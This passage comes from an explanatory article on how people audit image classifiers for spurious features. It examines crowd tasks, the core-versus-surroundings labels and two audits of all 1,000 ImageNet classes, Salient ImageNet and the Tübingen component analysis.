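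One explanation, from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, is that people can solve this task by grouping pictures by meaning. In their example, the weakly activating reference pictures make it clear that the feature does not respond to corn. A participant can therefore reject a new photograph of corn and choose the other one without knowing what the feature does respond to. Three participants in the 2020 experiments said that the weakly activating pictures were important to their decisions.

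To test this, Colin and colleagues repeated trials from a larger study that used the same task on nine models. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which should reveal little or nothing about the feature. If the task measured only understanding, accuracy should have fallen to chance, or 50%. For a ResNet-50, 62 participants chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a newer type of classifier called a vision transformer, 46 participants chose correctly in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both results are significantly above chance.

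The effect accounts for only part of the original scores. With proper references, people had scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. Relative to the new baselines instead of 50%, they gained 23 points on the ResNet-50 and about 26 on the transformer, so the ResNet-50 no longer has an advantage. The strongly activating images therefore help people a great deal, but the usual task overstates this help, by different amounts for different models.

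Even with the control, participants can also choose the right image for the wrong reason, and this problem matters more for finding shortcuts. If a feature responds to water and its strongest images all show ducks on ponds, a participant who thinks it responds to ducks will still correctly choose a new photograph of a duck on a pond over one of a truck. Any description that correlates with the true pattern can lead to the right choice, and a background shortcut by definition correlates with the object.

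### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two pictures with two tasks that offer nothing to eliminate. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people, on features of six vision transformers. (These features were directions extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network meant to separate patterns that share a unit.)

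People did well at pointing, with median scores from 71 to 86 across the six models on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers scored descriptions with CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, by comparing each description with crops from the feature's top-activating images. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.27, against 0.19 for descriptions paired with the wrong feature. The descriptions therefore carried some information, but the researchers acknowledge that CLIP scores don't prove they were correct.

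Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate how well they did. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which ranked last of the six models on both pointing and agreement between descriptions, and second to last on how well the descriptions fitted. This weakens the case that the ease and confidence ratings in the earlier crowd study are a sign that people had understood the features.

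People did better on models whose features respond in small, well-defined areas. Across the six models, the pointing score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how concentrated the responses were. Six models are a small sample, and a pattern across models may not hold across the features of one model. If it does, background audits would be harder, because sky, water and grass usually fill large parts of a picture. The pattern would also fit the higher failure rate of spurious features in the consistency check.

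### One feature, several patterns

All of this assumes that each feature represents one pattern. Singla and colleagues also showed their displays to 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, who each examined the features for two groups of images. Ten could describe the features in both groups. The other four could not describe those in one group, sometimes because a feature seemed to represent two or more things, such as sky and wires.

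To see how this can mislead an audit, suppose that such a feature has a value of 5 when wires are present and 3 when there is open sky. Its top-activating images in the whole dataset will all show wires, and five careful annotators will all write "wires". Now suppose the feature has a weight of 1.0 for the class "airship". A typical airship photograph has sky and no wires, so the feature adds 3.0 to the score because of the sky. The auditor records that the classifier associates airships with wires. If someone then tests this by editing wires out of airship photographs, there will be nothing to remove, and a real dependence on sky will go unnoticed. (The numbers are invented.)

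Choosing the images separately for each class helps. Singla and Feizi showed only images that the robust model assigned to the class in question, so their display for "airship" would have shown sky. Images from one class tend to share many patterns, though, so Wong and colleagues used two classes. But if half of their display showed wires and the other half showed sky, annotators would probably report no common pattern.

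People can't always tell whether a feature has one meaning or several. One practitioner complained that the model was using the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas. Many spatulas have parallel slots, so the feature might respond to parallel lines. Whether people see one pattern or two depends partly on whether they can think of a description that covers both.

### What the strongest images leave out

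A feature can also have a single obvious pattern at its highest activations and respond to something else at lower ones. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) shows this with a small network that sorts white shapes on a black background into squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, the shape's position indicated its class, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

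The researchers then ranked images by the network's score for "square". The top six were all large squares, and they were not concentrated on the left. An annotator who saw only these images would call the feature a square detector and see no sign of a shortcut. The researchers also drew six random images from the point where the score changes from positive to negative. Three were other shapes on the left, and three were squares, only one of them on the left. The network gave shapes on the left higher scores, so other shapes there scored about the same as squares elsewhere.

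If the network only added a bonus for position, large squares on the left should still have ranked highest. More likely, position matters more when the shape is unclear, so it has the most influence on the images that an audit does not display. The evidence is limited to a few images from a toy problem, and the researchers ranked images by a class score, not by a feature from an inner layer. But the mechanism does not seem specific to class scores. If a feature responds strongly to a duck's head and weakly to water, its top-activating images would be full of heads, but the water could still add to the "drake" score in thousands of other photographs.

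According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), researchers usually grade a description by showing people the top-activating images and counting how many fit it. This measures recall, the share of strongly activating images that the description covers. It has the same limitation, because it does not measure how many of the images that fit the description activate the feature.

For example, suppose a feature activates on 500 out of 50,000 images, and all 500 contain water, but so do 4,500 others. The description "water" gets a perfect grade because it covers every activating image, yet the feature is inactive on nine out of ten images with water. It may respond only to ripples, or to a waterline across the middle of the picture. If we treat both the feature and the description as either on or off, their correlation is only about 0.30.

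A newer crowd study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), measured this correlation over the full range of activation. The researchers took 100 random features from each of two ImageNet classifiers, with machine-written descriptions from five methods, and crowd workers marked which images fitted each description. The study cost $720 because the researchers sampled the most informative images and combined the workers' answers more efficiently. They estimate that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost about $108,000.

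Average correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, depending on the method, the classifier and how the researchers combined the workers' answers. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations rather than just the highest ones. The correlations are low partly because a yes-or-no description cannot track a continuous value exactly, and labelling errors reduce them further. People might write better descriptions than these methods did, but if they worked from the same few top-activating images, they would also lack information about lower activations.

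### What agreement between annotators proves

Most audits settle disagreements by a majority vote among five annotators, which works well against carelessness. When Oikarinen and colleagues had crowd workers label images for clear concepts such as "lizard", individual answers were wrong about 13% of the time. If five people independently make mistakes at that rate, the majority is wrong only about 1.8% of the time.

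Annotators in an audit all look at the same pictures, so their mistakes are not independent. If every top-activating image shows a duck on a pond and the feature responds to the waterline, all five annotators may write "duck", and another fifty would probably do the same. Agreement is good evidence that the pictures contain a conspicuous pattern, but much weaker evidence that this pattern activates the feature, especially when several patterns always occur together.

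Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. People may disagree because the feature responds to several things, because it responds to a real pattern that has no common name, or because they used different words for the same part of a bird. An auditor who discards every feature without a majority description will lose some important ones.

A better check is to measure the feature's activation on photographs that contain only one of the candidate patterns, such as ducks on grass or ponds without ducks. This takes little computing once someone has a description to test, and it would expose a wrong description even if all five annotators had agreed on it.

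## What the labels "object" and "surroundings" mean

Annotators who correctly describe a feature as responding to rippled water in photographs of drakes must still decide whether the ripples belong to the drake or are in its surroundings. The auditor treats the answer "in the surroundings" as a warning. Audits have worded this question differently, and the wording affects which features get the warning.

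### Part of the object, or only next to it

Wong and colleagues let their annotators choose between "part of the object" and "part of its surroundings". Singla and Feizi let theirs choose between the main object, a separate object and the background. They showed annotators the displays of the feature next to the class's name, definition, Wikipedia links and three sample photographs. They labeled the feature spurious if at least three of the five annotators chose either "separate object" or "background", and core otherwise.

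The instructions gave examples of each answer. Whiskers are part of a cat, greenery behind a grasshopper is background, and a baby in a bassinet or graffiti on a freight car is a separate object. The baby lies inside the bassinet and the graffiti is on the car's surface, so annotators were judging what belongs to the class, with location as a guide. If they had only two answers to choose from, they would have had to call the graffiti either part of the car or part of its surroundings, neither of which fits well.

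Singla and Feizi define core features as those that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those likely to occur with the object but not part of it. These definitions leave out anything that is only sometimes part of the object, such as a buckle on a purse. The questionnaire omitted the word "always", so in practice a feature on any part of the object counted as core.

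### The dog's limbs

In their first trials, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Annotators then marked limbs as spurious for the class "dog", because people can still recognise a dog without seeing its limbs. The researchers switched to asking what is part of the object, which makes limbs a core feature.

The annotators had applied the first definition correctly. A dog has many recognisable parts, and people can usually recognise it with any one of them missing, so under a definition based on removal, almost every part could count as spurious. The new definition avoids this and is easier to apply. But the old one was closer to the worry about shortcuts in one respect, because it concerned what someone needs to see to recognise the object.

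### From correlated to harmful

*Spurious Features Everywhere* defines three steps, each depending more than the last on what the classifier does. Let K be the set of images that contain an object of some class, such as "hummingbird", and S the set of images that contain some cue, such as a bird feeder.

- The cue is *correlated* with the class if it often appears with the object but can also appear without it. In set notation, both K ∩ S and S \ K contain images.
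- It becomes *spurious* when the classifier picks it up as a feature of the class.
- It is *harmful* when the cue alone is enough to make the classifier predict the class, with no such object in the image.

The set condition is very weak without the word "often". One photograph of a hummingbird near a car and one of a car without a hummingbird would satisfy it.

Annotators cannot settle the second and third steps from photographs alone, because both depend on how the classifier behaves. A feature that Singla and Feizi's annotators marked as spurious is therefore not necessarily harmful. The two groups use "spurious" for different things, so a count of spurious features from one audit is not directly comparable with a count of harmful ones from another.

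The paper distinguishes two ways a cue can do harm. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier predicts the class for everything in K ∪ S, when it should do so only for K. About 15% of the hummingbird photographs in the training set show a feeder, another 15% show part of one, and hummingbird feeders appear in no other class. The classifier therefore learns to label a feeder as a hummingbird even when there is no bird. Test accuracy won't reveal this error if the test photographs also show feeders only with hummingbirds.

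In a *spurious shared feature*, the cue appears in two classes but more often in one. Fireboats and fountains both produce jets of water, but more of the training images with jets show fireboats. The classifier therefore labels many fountains as fireboats, and these errors lower its test accuracy.

The same cue can cause both problems. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers appear in many photographs of bees. When the researchers showed four classifiers photographs of bees on a feeder, the classifiers predicted "hummingbird", although "bee" was one of the available classes.

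*Corner Cases* (2025) applies a similar test to whole classes. The researchers painted the objects out of ImageNet photographs and treated a class as highly spurious if models could still predict it. Snorkels, bobsleds and geysers were highly spurious, while several dog breeds were among the least spurious. The test shows how well models can predict a class from the rest of the picture, but does not identify which cue they use.

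### What the causal graph leaves out

Singla and Feizi also give a more formal definition, citing *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* by Khani and Liang (2020). The definition is a causal graph of the core features C, the label L and the spurious features S.

L ← C → S

The core features cause both the label and the spurious features, which explains why those two are correlated. Once C is known, the correlation disappears:

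P(L | C, S) = P(L | C)

If you can already see that the bird is a duck, a pond behind it gives you no further information about whether it is a duck.

Singla and Feizi call this definition incomplete because it ignores other possible confounding factors. For example, in the chest X-rays, the hospital affected both the metal token and how common pneumonia was among the patients. The token and the label therefore had a common cause that does not appear in the graph.

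The arrows can also point the wrong way. A feeder is there first and attracts the hummingbird, so the bird does not cause the feeder to appear. The equation can still hold if the feeder affects the label only by attracting the bird, but the core features are no longer a common cause.

The equation also assumes complete knowledge of the core features, which is a more serious problem for an auditor. A classifier has only pixels, and the object may be blurred, cropped or half hidden. In an invented example, the visible part of an animal fits a cow and a camel equally well, and 90% of cows but only 5% of camels stand on grass. Seeing grass then raises the probability of a cow from 50% to about 95%. The background is useful evidence here, even if it would add nothing to a full view of the animal.

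### Cases that do not fit the labels

A burning match is a real example of this. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* treats the flame as spurious for the class "matchstick" because a flame is not part of the stick. But the flame's brightness can hide the stick, and in one of the paper's photographs most of the stick is outside the frame. The classifier got that photograph right because of the flame, and a person would probably have used the flame too. The label is correct that the flame is not part of a matchstick, but it does not show that using the flame is a mistake. Using it still carries some risk, because a flame alone doesn't distinguish a match from a lighter, and the same feature also counts as spurious for "lighter".

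Another feature in the same paper seems to respond to mountains. Annotators marked it as spurious for "Alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski", and as core for "mountain", "valley" and "volcano". As with the pattern shared by "suit" and "groom", the label depends on the class, so an auditor cannot list the feature itself as bad. The researchers take this as a sign that networks have trouble telling which patterns are essential to a class. In the more mundane explanation from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, some features end up with both labels because the network has only 2,048 features for 1,000 classes.

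The label "spurious" fits the worry about shortcuts in the case of the ibex, because an ibex in a zoo is still an ibex. "Core" is less reassuring than it sounds for the volcano. Although a mountain may be part of a volcano, most mountains are not volcanoes, so a classifier that relied on this feature alone would confuse the two.

"Space bar" is one of three classes for which Singla and Feizi found that all five inspected features were spurious. The surrounding keys are not part of the space bar, so the label is correct. But unlike the grass under a cow, the keys are present in almost any setting where someone would photograph a space bar. A classifier that relies on them will rarely fail because the setting has changed, but it may confuse a space bar with a keyboard, which is a separate ImageNet class. That might be one reason a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified only 59% of the space-bar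 training images.

For the class "lakeside", annotators marked a feature that responds to water as spurious, presumably because they took the shore to be the main object and the lake to be its background. That label seems entirely wrong. Water is part of what defines a lakeside, so it should be core by Singla and Feizi's own definition. Object and surroundings are hard to separate when a class names a place, and an auditor who made the classifier ignore water would remove most of what defines this class.

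By contrast, the purse buckle is on the object and would count as core, but the classifier seems to depend on it too much. Singla and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.85% of the purses in the training set. The error rate was 41.79% among purses that activated the buckle feature only weakly, and these purses accounted for 64% of all the errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the other purses.

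Singla and colleagues call the buckle an *overemphasized feature*, meaning one that is causally related to the class but that the classifier relies on too much. They reserve "spurious correlation" for cues that are causally unrelated to the class, such as food on a plate. The distinction is hard to apply, and they later describe the buckle as "correlated, not causal". The evidence is also only correlational. Purses without buckles may be unusual in other ways, and the researchers did not edit the buckles out to check.

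If the classifier does depend on buckles, they fit the definition of a shortcut, because the cue works on the training data and would fail in a shop that sells mostly drawstring purses. The wording that Singla and Feizi abandoned would probably have caught it, because a purse without a buckle is still a purse. Other shortcuts are also found on the object. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) groups 124 spurious correlations in vision-language models into categories, one of which covers physical properties such as texture and material.

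### Is context fair evidence?

Many people would object to penalising a classifier for using the surroundings. People use context to become more confident in a judgment, as *Spurious Features Everywhere* acknowledges. Someone assessing earthquake damage from satellite pictures would reasonably consider the neighbouring buildings. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) describes such context as both informative and a potential shortcut. Neighbours usually belong to the same class, so using them "helps on average and hurts on the exceptions", such as an intact house in a ruined street.

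Removing context can also make a classifier worse. Khani and Liang found that, in a simple linear model, removing spurious features can lower accuracy, even when every label occurs equally often with each spurious feature. It can also make the model more susceptible to other spurious features. Preventing a classifier from using anything in the surroundings could therefore replace a known shortcut with one that nobody has identified.

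*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* includes an attempt to measure how often spurious features help and how often they hurt. For each class, the researchers took all the images that a robust ResNet-50 assigned to it and divided them into correct and incorrect predictions. They averaged the values of the class's core features in each group, did the same for its spurious features, and calculated a relative difference for each kind:

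D = (average in incorrect predictions − average in correct predictions) / the larger of the two averages

In one of the paper's examples, the model mistakes a fireboat for an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cloud feature averages 2.0 in images the model wrongly calls "airship" and 1.5 in images of real airships, so its D is +0.25. If the core features average 0.6 and 1.2 in the same two groups, their D is −0.5. The core features were correctly lower in the wrong images, but the spurious cloud feature was higher, so the researchers would count this as a class in which spurious features hurt. Spurious features help when the pattern is reversed, with core features higher in the wrong images and spurious features higher in the right ones.

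The researchers could compare the 324 classes that had at least one feature of each kind. In 101 of them, the two differences had opposite signs. Spurious features hurt in 84 of these classes and helped in the other 17. The paper gives the share of classes where they hurt as 85%, but 84 out of 101 is 83%.

This is weaker evidence against context than it looks. The 101 classes are less than a third of the total, and the method supports no conclusion about the other 223. The comparison also seems likely to favour the finding that spurious features hurt. An image without an airship can be labelled "airship" only if something else raises the score, so incorrect predictions will tend to combine high activation of spurious features with low activation of core ones. That would happen even with a classifier that used context sensibly. And the averages do not show how many real airships the classifier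 would have missed without the sky.

The analysis suggests that context contributes to errors in many classes, but it cannot show that context does more harm than good overall. The researchers warn that removing spurious features completely may have unintended consequences, and they recommend looking at each class separately.

An auditor can reply that "in the surroundings" was only meant to mark a candidate for testing, like the fence and the water that Wong and colleagues edited into other photographs. This is a good reply if somebody runs the tests, but it does not help with the purse buckle, because a feature on the object never becomes a candidate.

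The tests are necessary because the same cue can matter a great deal to one model and much less to another. *SpurLens* (2025) compares how well vision-language models recognise an object with and without a particular cue. A gymnast in the image changed recognition of a balance beam by 73.3 percentage points for Qwen2-VL but only 10.0 for the newer Qwen 3.5. Annotators would label the gymnast "surroundings" for both models, because a gymnast is not part of the beam. By contrast, a diploma changed recognition of an academic gown by 25 to 32 points in all five models.

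Asking people a different question may also help. Singla and colleagues told their 14 machine-learning practitioners to imagine they were about to deploy the classifier, then asked whether each feature was necessary for the task or a spurious correlation. One participant thought a feature was a hair detector and said it "should not be used for Seat Belts". Another thought the classifier was using a dog's face and should also use the legs and coat. The second participant described a cue that is legitimate but insufficient, which annotators cannot express by choosing between object and surroundings.

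### The same cue in two settings

Whether a classifier should use a cue also depends on where it will be used. On a website where people upload photographs of birds, for example, a feeder is good evidence for a hummingbird if most of the feeders in the photographs have hummingbirds at them. This evidence is especially useful when the bird is blurred or partly hidden.

Suppose someone installs the same classifier in a camera that points at a feeder all day. The feeder is in every frame, but a hummingbird appears in only one in a hundred. If the feeder alone is enough to trigger the prediction, the classifier will output "hummingbird" for every frame and be wrong 99% of the time. Annotators would label the feeder as surroundings in both settings, but only the camera setting makes that a good reason to stop the classifier from using the feeder.

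## Two audits of all 1,000 ImageNet classes

Two feature audits covered every class in ImageNet. In the earlier one, researchers at the University of Maryland paid crowd workers to judge five features for each class. Singla and Feizi started with 232 classes, and *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* added the other 768. *Spurious Features Everywhere* describes the later audit, at the University of Tübingen, which found the hummingbird feeder. One machine-learning researcher there looked at ten combinations of features for each class, and a second person checked everything the first had flagged.

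The crowd workers marked 12.6% of their features as spurious, while the Tübingen researchers flagged about 3.2% of their combinations. Both teams used robust ResNet-50s of almost equal accuracy (57.9% and 57.4%), so the gap probably comes more from how they chose what to inspect and what they asked about it than from the models.

### Choosing five features out of 2,048

Nobody can look at 2,048 features for each of 1,000 classes. An earlier method called Barlow, which Singla and colleagues named after the psychologist Horace Barlow, selected features by their connection with the classifier's errors. It uses the mutual information between a feature F and a variable E, which is 1 when the classifier gets an image wrong and 0 when it gets it right:

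I(F; E) = H(E) − H(E | F)

H(E), the entropy of E, measures in bits your uncertainty about whether the classifier will get an image wrong. H(E | F) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the feature's value. In the purse example, the error rate of 30.85% gives an H(E) of about 0.89 bits. Knowing only whether the buckle feature is weak or strong lowers this to about 0.85 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.04 bits.

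Barlow keeps the 20 features with the highest mutual information and fits a shallow decision tree that uses them to split the images into groups with higher and lower error rates. For the images that a standard ResNet-50 had labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback", the tree split on a feature that seems to respond to dog collars. The label was wrong for 20.9% of all these images, and for 31.8% of those on which the collar feature was weak.

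This way of selecting features fails when the classifier makes no mistakes, because H(E) is then zero and so is the mutual information of every feature. If every drake in the data were on a pond and the classifier recognised all of them by the water, Barlow would have no errors to explain. It can find a shortcut when the cue is missing from some photographs and the errors are concentrated there, as they were with purses. But it misses shortcuts that produce correct answers, and test accuracy doesn't reveal those either.

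Singla and Feizi therefore replaced it with an importance score that takes no account of errors:

importance(c, k) = w(c,k) × average of F(k) over the training images that the robust model assigns to class c

Here is how it would rank four features for "drake", with invented numbers:

| Feature | Weight for "drake" | Average value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| feathers | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
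| flat bill | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| reeds | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

An auditor with time for two features would inspect water and feathers rather than reeds, which have the largest weight but are rare in these photographs. A class score is a sum of weighted features, so the importance scores of all the features add up to the class's average score on these images, apart from a constant.

Averaging can also hide a strong cue. Suppose reeds appear in only 5% of the drake photographs, and the reeds feature has a value of 2.0 in those. It adds 6.0 to the score in each of them, far more than water usually does. But averaged over all the photographs, it ranks last, so no annotator would see it.

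Five features may also account for only a small part of the decision. When Wong and colleagues tested a robust ResNet-50 with its original decision layer, it classified only 29% of images correctly using its top ten features. The comparison is rough because they ranked features by weight alone.

### What the crowd workers did

Each task covered one feature and one class. The left half of the worker's screen showed the top five photographs with their heatmaps and feature attacks, and the right half described the class. Workers chose between main object, separate object and background, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained their choice in writing.

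Marking a feature as spurious required three workers, but they did not have to agree on where the feature was. Two votes for "separate object" and one for "background" were enough.

Workers earned 10 cents per task and about $8 an hour on average, which implies that a task took about 45 seconds. Barlow's annotators earned 50 cents per task and about $12 an hour, which implies about two and a half minutes per task. For the Maryland audit, the researchers admitted only workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more, and paid a bonus for detailed reasons.

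These rules help against careless workers, but they can't settle borderline cases. For the class "groom", four of the five features have very similar top-activating images. *Spurious Features Everywhere* reports that the workers marked three of them as spurious and one as core, and that three of the four votes were 3 to 2. If every worker had a 60% chance of placing such a feature off the object, a majority of five would mark it as spurious about 68% of the time and as core about 32%, so near-identical displays can easily get different labels.

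It is also unclear how many people judged each feature in the first round. Singla and Feizi report that 205 workers completed an average of 5.66 tasks each. That makes about 1,160 tasks, which matches the number of class-feature pairs. With five workers per pair, there should have been 5,800 answers, or about 28 per worker.

Taken literally, the figures would mean that only one person judged each feature, so there could be no majority vote. It seems more likely that someone divided the number of pairs by the number of workers and forgot that each pair needed five answers. Singla and Feizi print five separate reasons for each of two features, which fits the intended design. The second round's figures also fit it, since 137 workers averaging 140.15 tasks each would give about 19,200 answers, or five for each of 3,840 pairs.

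The second round had only 137 participants, who gave 140 answers each on average, so one person's idea of what belongs to an object could affect the labels of many classes.

### 630 spurious features in 357 classes

In the first round, workers marked 160 of 1,160 class-feature pairs as spurious, or 13.8%. Singla and Feizi had chosen the 232 classes in this round because a standard or a robust ResNet-50 was most or least accurate on them. The remaining 768 classes had a similar rate, with 468 spurious pairs out of 3,840, or 12.2%. Across all 1,000 classes, workers marked 630 of 5,000 pairs as spurious, and these pairs were spread over 357 classes.

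In 15 classes, including "miniskirt", "seatbelt" and "space bar", all five features were spurious. In some others, including "hippopotamus", "jellyfish" and "bullet train", the most important feature was spurious. But spurious features were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks, and the workers would probably have found many more if they had looked at ten features per class. Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough audit may need to inspect more than five.

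The total of 630 is the number of class-feature pairs, so it is larger than the number of different cues. Feature 925 counts three times because workers marked it as spurious for "black swan", "red-breasted merganser" and "hippopotamus". The near-identical features for "groom" also count separately.

Features that several classes share can help explain why a classifier confuses them. Singla and Feizi found that "titi" (a monkey) and "junco" (a bird) shared tree branches as a feature, and that "plate" and "ice cream" shared food.

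### From five photographs to a million masks

The Maryland researchers turned the heatmaps into *masks*, soft outlines of the region that activates a feature, so that other people could alter that region and see how this affects a classifier. The first version of the dataset, Salient ImageNet, has masks for 52,521 images. The second, Salient ImageNet-1M, covers the whole ImageNet training set.

Masks are useful only if a feature's heatmaps highlight the same thing in many images. The consistency check on each feature's top 260 images gave these counts:

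| Label | Pairs | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4,370 | 4,216 | 154 | 96.48% |
| Spurious | 630 | 547 | 83 | 86.83% |
| All | 5,000 | 4,763 | 237 | 95.26% |

The overall rate mostly reflects the core features, which make up 87% of the pairs. Spurious features are only an eighth of the pairs but more than a third of the failures. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* requires a majority of the five workers for a pass in its main text, but at least four in an appendix. If the appendix is right, some failed features would have passed under a simple majority.

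An original label can be correct and still fail the check if its cue is rare. An object's own parts are visible in most photographs of its class, but something that only accompanies the object may appear in few of them. If a cue appears in 15% of a class's 1,300 training images (195), at least 65 of the 260 images in the check must lack it, and the heatmaps for the lowest-ranked images will highlight something else. This could explain much of the gap, although the researchers did not test it.

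If the explanation is right, discarding the 83 failures would be a mistake, because a cue that appears in 15% of the photographs can still be a shortcut. The gap still means that the masks for spurious features are less reliable than the core masks, and anyone who uses them has to account for that. The researchers give this as one reason their later noise tests treat everything outside the core masks as non-core, instead of relying on the spurious masks.

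Most of the published masks also fall outside the range of the check. The University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* site lists 6,405,835 masks, five for each of the 1,281,167 training images. The 4,763 features that passed account for about 1.24 million of these, counting the 260 images that activate each feature most. The other 81% either belong to a feature that failed or come from images with lower activations, and the researchers warn that masks outside the top 260 may be of lower quality.

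### Combining features to find rare cues

The Tübingen researchers wanted to find cues that appear in only some of a class's images, such as the feeder. For each class, they ran a separate principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most.

For an image x and a class c, let ψ(x) be the list of the 2,048 products w(c,k) × F(k). Each product is one feature's contribution to the class score. Let m be the average of these lists over the class's training images. Principal component analysis finds a direction v₁ along which the images differ most from m, then a direction v₂ at right angles to it along which they differ most in what remains, and so on. The contribution of component l to the score is

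αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψ(x) − m))

and the contributions add up to the class score:

S(c) = average score of the class's training images + Σₗ αₗ(x)

The second factor of αₗ measures how far the image is from the average along the direction vₗ. The first factor converts that distance into a change in the score. If the positive and negative entries of vₗ cancel out, images can differ greatly along that direction without affecting the score.

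Suppose that two features respond to hummingbird feeders, one to red plastic and one to flower shapes. Over all hummingbird photographs, they contribute 0.6 and 1.0 to the score on average. In a photograph with a feeder they contribute 3.0 and 4.2, which is 2.4 and 3.2 above average. If a component has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the distance along it is 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 4.0. The entries of the direction add up to 1.4, so the component contributes 1.4 × 4.0 = 5.6. (The numbers are invented.)

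The Maryland importance scores for these two features would be about 0.6 and 1.0. If five other features averaged more than 1.0, annotators would see neither feature. The component stands out because photographs with feeders differ so much from those without.

Because the directions are at right angles, the components also repeat each other less often than single features do. In the Maryland audit, three of the five features for "badger" have the same five top-activating images, so workers judged the same photographs three times. To compare the methods fairly, the Tübingen researchers calculated components for the Maryland team's robust model and counted how often the same photograph appeared for two different features or two different components in a class. The worst class had 28 such repeats with single features and 10 with components.

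### A picture grown from grey

For each component, the Tübingen researchers also made a synthetic image by starting from a plain grey image and changing its pixels over 200 steps to increase αₗ. A feature attack starts from a photograph that already activates the feature, so it can be hard to tell which parts of the result were already in the photograph. The Tübingen method limits the total change to 30, ten times the limit used to train the Maryland robust model. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, would shift each colour value by about 20 out of 255.

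The grey starting image contained nothing, so anything recognisable in the result must come from the classifier. For one of the hummingbird components, a feeder appeared without a bird. If the classifier also gives such an image a high probability of being a hummingbird, that is a strong sign that the feeder alone can trigger the label. A real photograph of an empty feeder classified as a hummingbird would be stronger evidence, because the generated image was optimised to raise part of the hummingbird score.

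The researchers used these images to decide which components to inspect. For each class, they took the 128 components along which the class's images varied most and made a synthetic image for each component. They then kept the ten components whose synthetic images the classifier gave the highest probability of belonging to the class. This removes many components that vary a lot but cannot trigger the class by themselves.

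### One expert and 45 seconds per class

For each of the ten components, the labeller saw the synthetic image and the five training images with the highest αₗ. Each of these six images also had a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a method related to the one in the Maryland audit. The labeller marked a component as spurious only if it met three criteria:

1. The synthetic image mainly showed an object that did not belong to the class.
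2. The five training images consistently showed the same object.
3. The heatmaps were mostly red somewhere other than on the class object.

Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours in total. That is 4.5 seconds per component, a tenth of the time a crowd worker spent on one feature. This speed is plausible if a labeller can dismiss most components at a glance, for example because the synthetic image obviously shows a bird, but it leaves little time to notice subtle cues.

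The labeller flagged 337 components. A second person reviewed only those and removed 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. This review could remove false alarms but could not find spurious components the labeller had missed among the other 9,663. The small number of removals is also weak evidence of agreement, because the second person knew that a colleague had already judged all 337 to be spurious.

### Why the two rates differ

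| | *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* | *Spurious Features Everywhere* |
|---|---|---|
| Item | one feature | a weighted combination of features |
| Items per class | 5, chosen by average contribution to the score | 10, chosen by how strongly a synthetic image triggers the class |
| Annotators | 5 crowd workers per item | 1 researcher, then 1 checker for flagged items |
| Criterion | red region is not part of the object | synthetic image, photographs and heatmaps all point to something else |
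| Labelling time | about 310 hours | about 13 hours, plus checking |
| Items flagged | 630 of 5,000 (12.6%) | 322 of 10,000 (3.2%) |
| Classes affected | 357 | 233 |

The 310-hour figure is an estimate based on 25,000 answers at 45 seconds each. At 10 cents per answer, those answers would have cost about $2,500 in wages. Neither figure includes the researchers' own time or the heatmap check, which required another 25,000 answers.

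The Tübingen researchers flagged about half as many items as the crowd workers did and inspected twice as many, so their rate was about a quarter as high. If they had found the same 322 items among five components per class, their rate would have been 6.4%.

The rest probably comes mainly from the audits' different criteria. The crowd workers had to mark anything that was not part of the object, whether or not it could mislead the classifier. The Tübingen labellers looked for harmful spurious features, and the synthetic image had to show the cue in place of the object. For example, a classifier may use a patch of sky as weak evidence for many birds. The crowd workers would mark the sky as spurious, but the Tübingen labellers might never see it.

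The rules for settling disagreements also affect the counts. If each person has a 60% chance of flagging a borderline item, two people who must both agree would flag it 36% of the time, while a majority of five would flag it 68% of the time. Repeats, such as the features for "groom", raise the crowd's count further.

There is some evidence that the lower Tübingen rate does not come from a weaker method of finding cues. The Tübingen researchers applied their method to the Maryland model, looking at only five components per class, and report finding more spurious features than the crowd had, using the crowd's looser criteria. But they judged the results themselves and did not repeat the study with crowd workers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the components from the effect of who judged them.

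Neither rate is the share of an ImageNet classifier's features that are shortcuts, because both teams inspected items they had selected for their influence on a class. Even the team with the more generous criterion flagged nothing in 643 classes, but it inspected only five features in each.

### What researchers use the results for now

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly used these audits as an answer key for testing other methods. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) used Salient ImageNet to compare ways of dividing a class score among the regions of an image. One common way, the Shapley value, averages a region's effect over many versions of the image with different parts hidden. Another, the least core, divides the score so that no group of regions gets much less than it would score by itself.

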